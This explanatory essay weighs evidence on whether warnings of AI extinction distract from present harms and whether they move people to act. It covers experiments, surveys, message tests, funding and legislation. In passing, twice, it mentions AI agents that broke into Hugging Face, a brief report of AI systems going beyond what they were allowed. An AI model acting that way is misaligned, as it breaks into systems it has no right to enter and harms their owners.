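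## Whether warnings distract people or move them to act

People who work on the present harms of AI, such as biased algorithms and fake images, often complain that warnings of extinction distract from them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) defines this as the claim that focusing on hypothetical catastrophes diverts "attention and resources" from the harms current systems cause. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

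The complaint that warnings distract people can mean two things. People who read that AI could cause human extinction may worry less about biased algorithms. Or people's worries may stay the same while legislators, funders and editors spend their limited time and money on extinction. For example, a senator can hold a hearing on superintelligence instead of one on facial recognition, even if voters care about facial recognition as much as before.

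### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk make people worry less about AI's immediate harms. The two political scientists, at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

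Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's threat to human existence, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the June participants rated all three.

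The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | +0.28 (scale of 1 to 5) | below 0.005 |
| | June | +0.25 (1 to 5) | 0.01 |
| | June | +0.31 (1 to 10) | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | +0.18 (1 to 5) | below 0.005 |
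| | June | +0.12 (1 to 5) | 0.22 |
| | June | +0.14 (1 to 10) | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | +0.36 (1 to 10) | 0.37 |
| | June | +0.07 (1 to 10) | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | −0.42 (1 to 10) | 0.051 |
| | June | +0.11 (1 to 10) | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would seldom produce a change that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look true by chance even if all were false.

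Extinction headlines made people somewhat readier to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. In February they also made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of distraction, though in June this effect was smaller and may have been due to chance. The result closest to distraction came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance. The June experiment did not repeat this result. The two changes average about −0.16 points, and the published P-values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.2 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third of a point to no change. A large distraction effect on readers looks very unlikely, but the experiments can't exclude a small one.

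Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and concludes from her study that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Participants reasonably thought existential harm less likely than present harm. Oddly, they rated its impact about the same, even though human extinction is obviously worse than a biased hiring program. Perhaps people who had already given present harms a high score had little room left on the scale, or perhaps participants did not take "existential" literally.

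The experiment is also limited because its control group read nothing. Comparing against that group shows the effect of adding warnings to what people read. But newspapers have limited space, so a story about extinction may replace one about hiring software, and readers cannot worry about a problem they never hear of. An experiment on individual readers cannot show whether editors replace stories in this way.

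### Legislators, funders and editors

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that warnings simply distract individuals, but leaves open how warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee addressed this second kind of distraction when it said that exaggerated apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers.

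The critics' best example is the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise other harms, which they thought existing bodies could handle better. Still, the time ministers spent on existential risk left less time at the summit for those other harms.

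President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, suggests that warnings about advanced AI did not distract the government from other harms. It came five months after the Statement on AI Risk, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the largest models. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

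Funding for work on AI's present harms did not obviously fall either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased algorithms, $570,000 over five years, and the Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years. In August 2023 it gave the league $1.33 million over three years and the institute $1.1 million over two years. Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings, founded the institute. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that mostly concerns present harms.

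These grants are weak evidence, because interest in everything about AI grew after ChatGPT's release. The foundations might have given more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and they may have chosen the recipients before that spring's warnings.

A researcher could count legislative hearings by subject before and after a wave of warnings, but would have to decide what counts as distraction. Suppose a legislature used to hold ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and now holds thirty, half about catastrophes and half about present harms. Critics of the warnings could correctly say that the share of hearings about present harms has halved, and defenders that the number has risen by five. Even the smaller share would not show distraction if the legislature added the hearings only because of the warnings, since it would not otherwise have held them.

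### Believing a warning is not acting on it

People who argue about whether warnings work often confuse noticing a warning, believing it, ranking the danger high among the country's problems, and acting on it. Suppose that 690 of 1,000 people notice a warning, 300 believe it, 60 rank the danger high and six write to their representative. If a better message convinced another 100 people and the later proportions stayed the same, two more people would write.

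The survey at the Harvard event on 11 March 2026 measured what attendees believed. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that superintelligence would cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, of whom 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the before and after answers of the 89 people who responded both times.

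Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded, choosing one of seven ranges from under 5% to above 95%. They also said how confident they were and whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. After the event, they were also asked how much they had previously heard about the topic.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
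|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change. Fifty-four of the 89 people gave the same answer as before, and the share who put the risk at 40% or more grew only from 57% to 65%. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to grow.

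Twenty-nine people moved up and six moved down. Random changes of mind would have split more evenly, so something about the evening probably caused the shift, but without a control group, nobody can tell what it was. Soares' arguments may have convinced people, or an hour of thinking about extinction may have made any high number feel normal. Some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, though the survey was anonymous. A second audience, randomly chosen to hear a talk on something else, would have helped separate these explanations.

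The pattern by familiarity is also weak because people described their earlier knowledge only after the talk, and someone whom Soares had just persuaded may have decided that they had known little before. The fall among experts is based on only two people.

The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of the people a campaign has to reach would never attend such an event, and the audience's reactions are weak evidence of how they would respond. No one asked the audience again a month later to see whether their reactions had lasted.

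Field randomly assigned AI experts different texts, including a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The texts barely changed the experts' opinions either.

In a pilot study, Noah Wilson found much larger effects among newcomers. After spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But he asked people whether they had changed their minds, which encourages them to say yes out of politeness, and *Effective AI Outreach* reports a sample of only 100. Wilson also had a reason to hope for these results, because he wants to build a mass movement for AI safety.

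### The argument for talking about nearer harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction is the wrong subject for anyone who wants the public to act. They come from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want voters to demand rules against it, but think three years of prominent warnings have not produced a lasting movement.

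Some argue that warnings about artificial general intelligence fail to move people for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, so they dismiss a message that everyone may die. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unreal. They also remember and care about things they can connect with their own lives, which is hard to do with a takeover by a superintelligence.

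All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI messages. Hoes and Gilardi's results raise a problem for the claim about death. Headlines about extinction raised people's estimates of what AI could do, which should not have happened if people defended themselves against the thought of extinction.

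Nuclear war is another awkward case. The 1983 television film *The Day After* affected public opinion even though its depiction of the aftermath reminded viewers of death on an enormous scale. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is fair, but it suggests that warnings of catastrophe can work once people have seen something similar on a smaller scale. Their paper came out in November 2025, eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

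A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages and asked which would make the participant most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

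This method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks them well but is poor at showing how much any of them would achieve. Suppose 12% of readers would sign a petition after reading a message about jobs, and 11% after reading one about extinction. If most readers found the jobs message slightly more compelling, the extinction message could lose nearly every comparison even though it would bring in only one fewer signature per hundred readers. The test included no petition, so it did not measure this difference.

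Their own focus groups also raise doubts about whether the winning message, however compelling, would lead people to write to a representative. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

The authors' campaigning aim is a reason to check their interpretation, but it doesn't explain the ranking. People who fear extinction would presumably have preferred to find that warning about it works. On the other hand, Seismic had recommended talking about nearer harms before this test, and an agency that designs campaigns benefits when clients believe they need new messages.

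### Tests that complicate it

A randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, supports half of the argument. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, describes the trial, which took place in March 2026. In it, 3,467 British adults read about different harms and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index of willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Extinction came last, as it had in the American test, but job losses did far worse than they had there.

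The index seems to measure each harm relative to the strongest one, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. The lab also offered participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed it. Signing is much better evidence of action than a stated intention, but the overall figure can't show whether readers of the extinction text signed less often.

Other tests suggest that the subject matters less than how a campaigner presents it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment with stories about people harmed by AI. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. It was set in the future and was the only invented story; the others were real and came from the news. Readers could picture a single victim more easily than the eight billion people in a warning about everyone.

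Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends combining near and distant harms. In July and August 2026 the firm played messages to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The story that worked in every group began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and finally to catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and a dial records only a momentary reaction, but the result suggests that a warning can still mention extinction at the end.

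The studies measured different outcomes, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

| Study | Noticing | Believing | Ranking the danger high | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | No | Capability, likelihood and impact | Measured, but not among the main results | Petition offered, but not among the main results |
| Harvard event | No | Probability and confidence | Agreement that it should be a global priority | No |
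| Wilson's pilot | No | Change that people reported themselves | No | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Google searches | Level of concern in polls | AI compared with other problems | Only what people said would make them act |
| Social Change Lab | No | No | No | Stated willingness and a real petition |

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines can raise belief in the risk, but these headlines still rank last when people say what would make them act. None of these studies measured what people did weeks after seeing a warning.

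### What people have actually done

The search data that Trippenbach and colleagues collected measure only public attention. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Statement on AI Risk came out, signed by industry leaders, and were otherwise very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. His death apparently led more people to look up regulation than the statement had.

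*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same contrast in protests. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction from AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest so far, held in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. But signing a petition takes much less time than travelling to a protest, so the 2023 pause letter is a fairer comparison. More than 30,000 people signed it, though they came from all over the world rather than one small town, and the pause they called for did not happen.

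A town council can reject a data centre, so local campaigners know whom to pressure and can tell whether they have won. This advantage has little to do with psychology, and people campaigning about superintelligence lack it because nobody has comparable power over the technology. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab described protests about AI as scattered and tied to specific harms, unlike the climate movement, which had joined many such concerns together.

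Extinction warnings may work better on legislators than on the public. A three-person team at ControlAI, a campaign group, used a message about catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The team did this through meetings, without a mass movement. However, the parliamentarians have only stated their support, and Britain's AI bill has stalled.

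Campaigners who begin with nearer harms may instead win rules that do nothing about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over a child's death will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against more dangerous systems. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. So far the results look more like age limits. California passed a law on companion chatbots, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations, and Britain extended its Online Safety Act to chatbots. If voters then feel that somebody has dealt with AI, concern about the nearer harm will have distracted them from the larger one.
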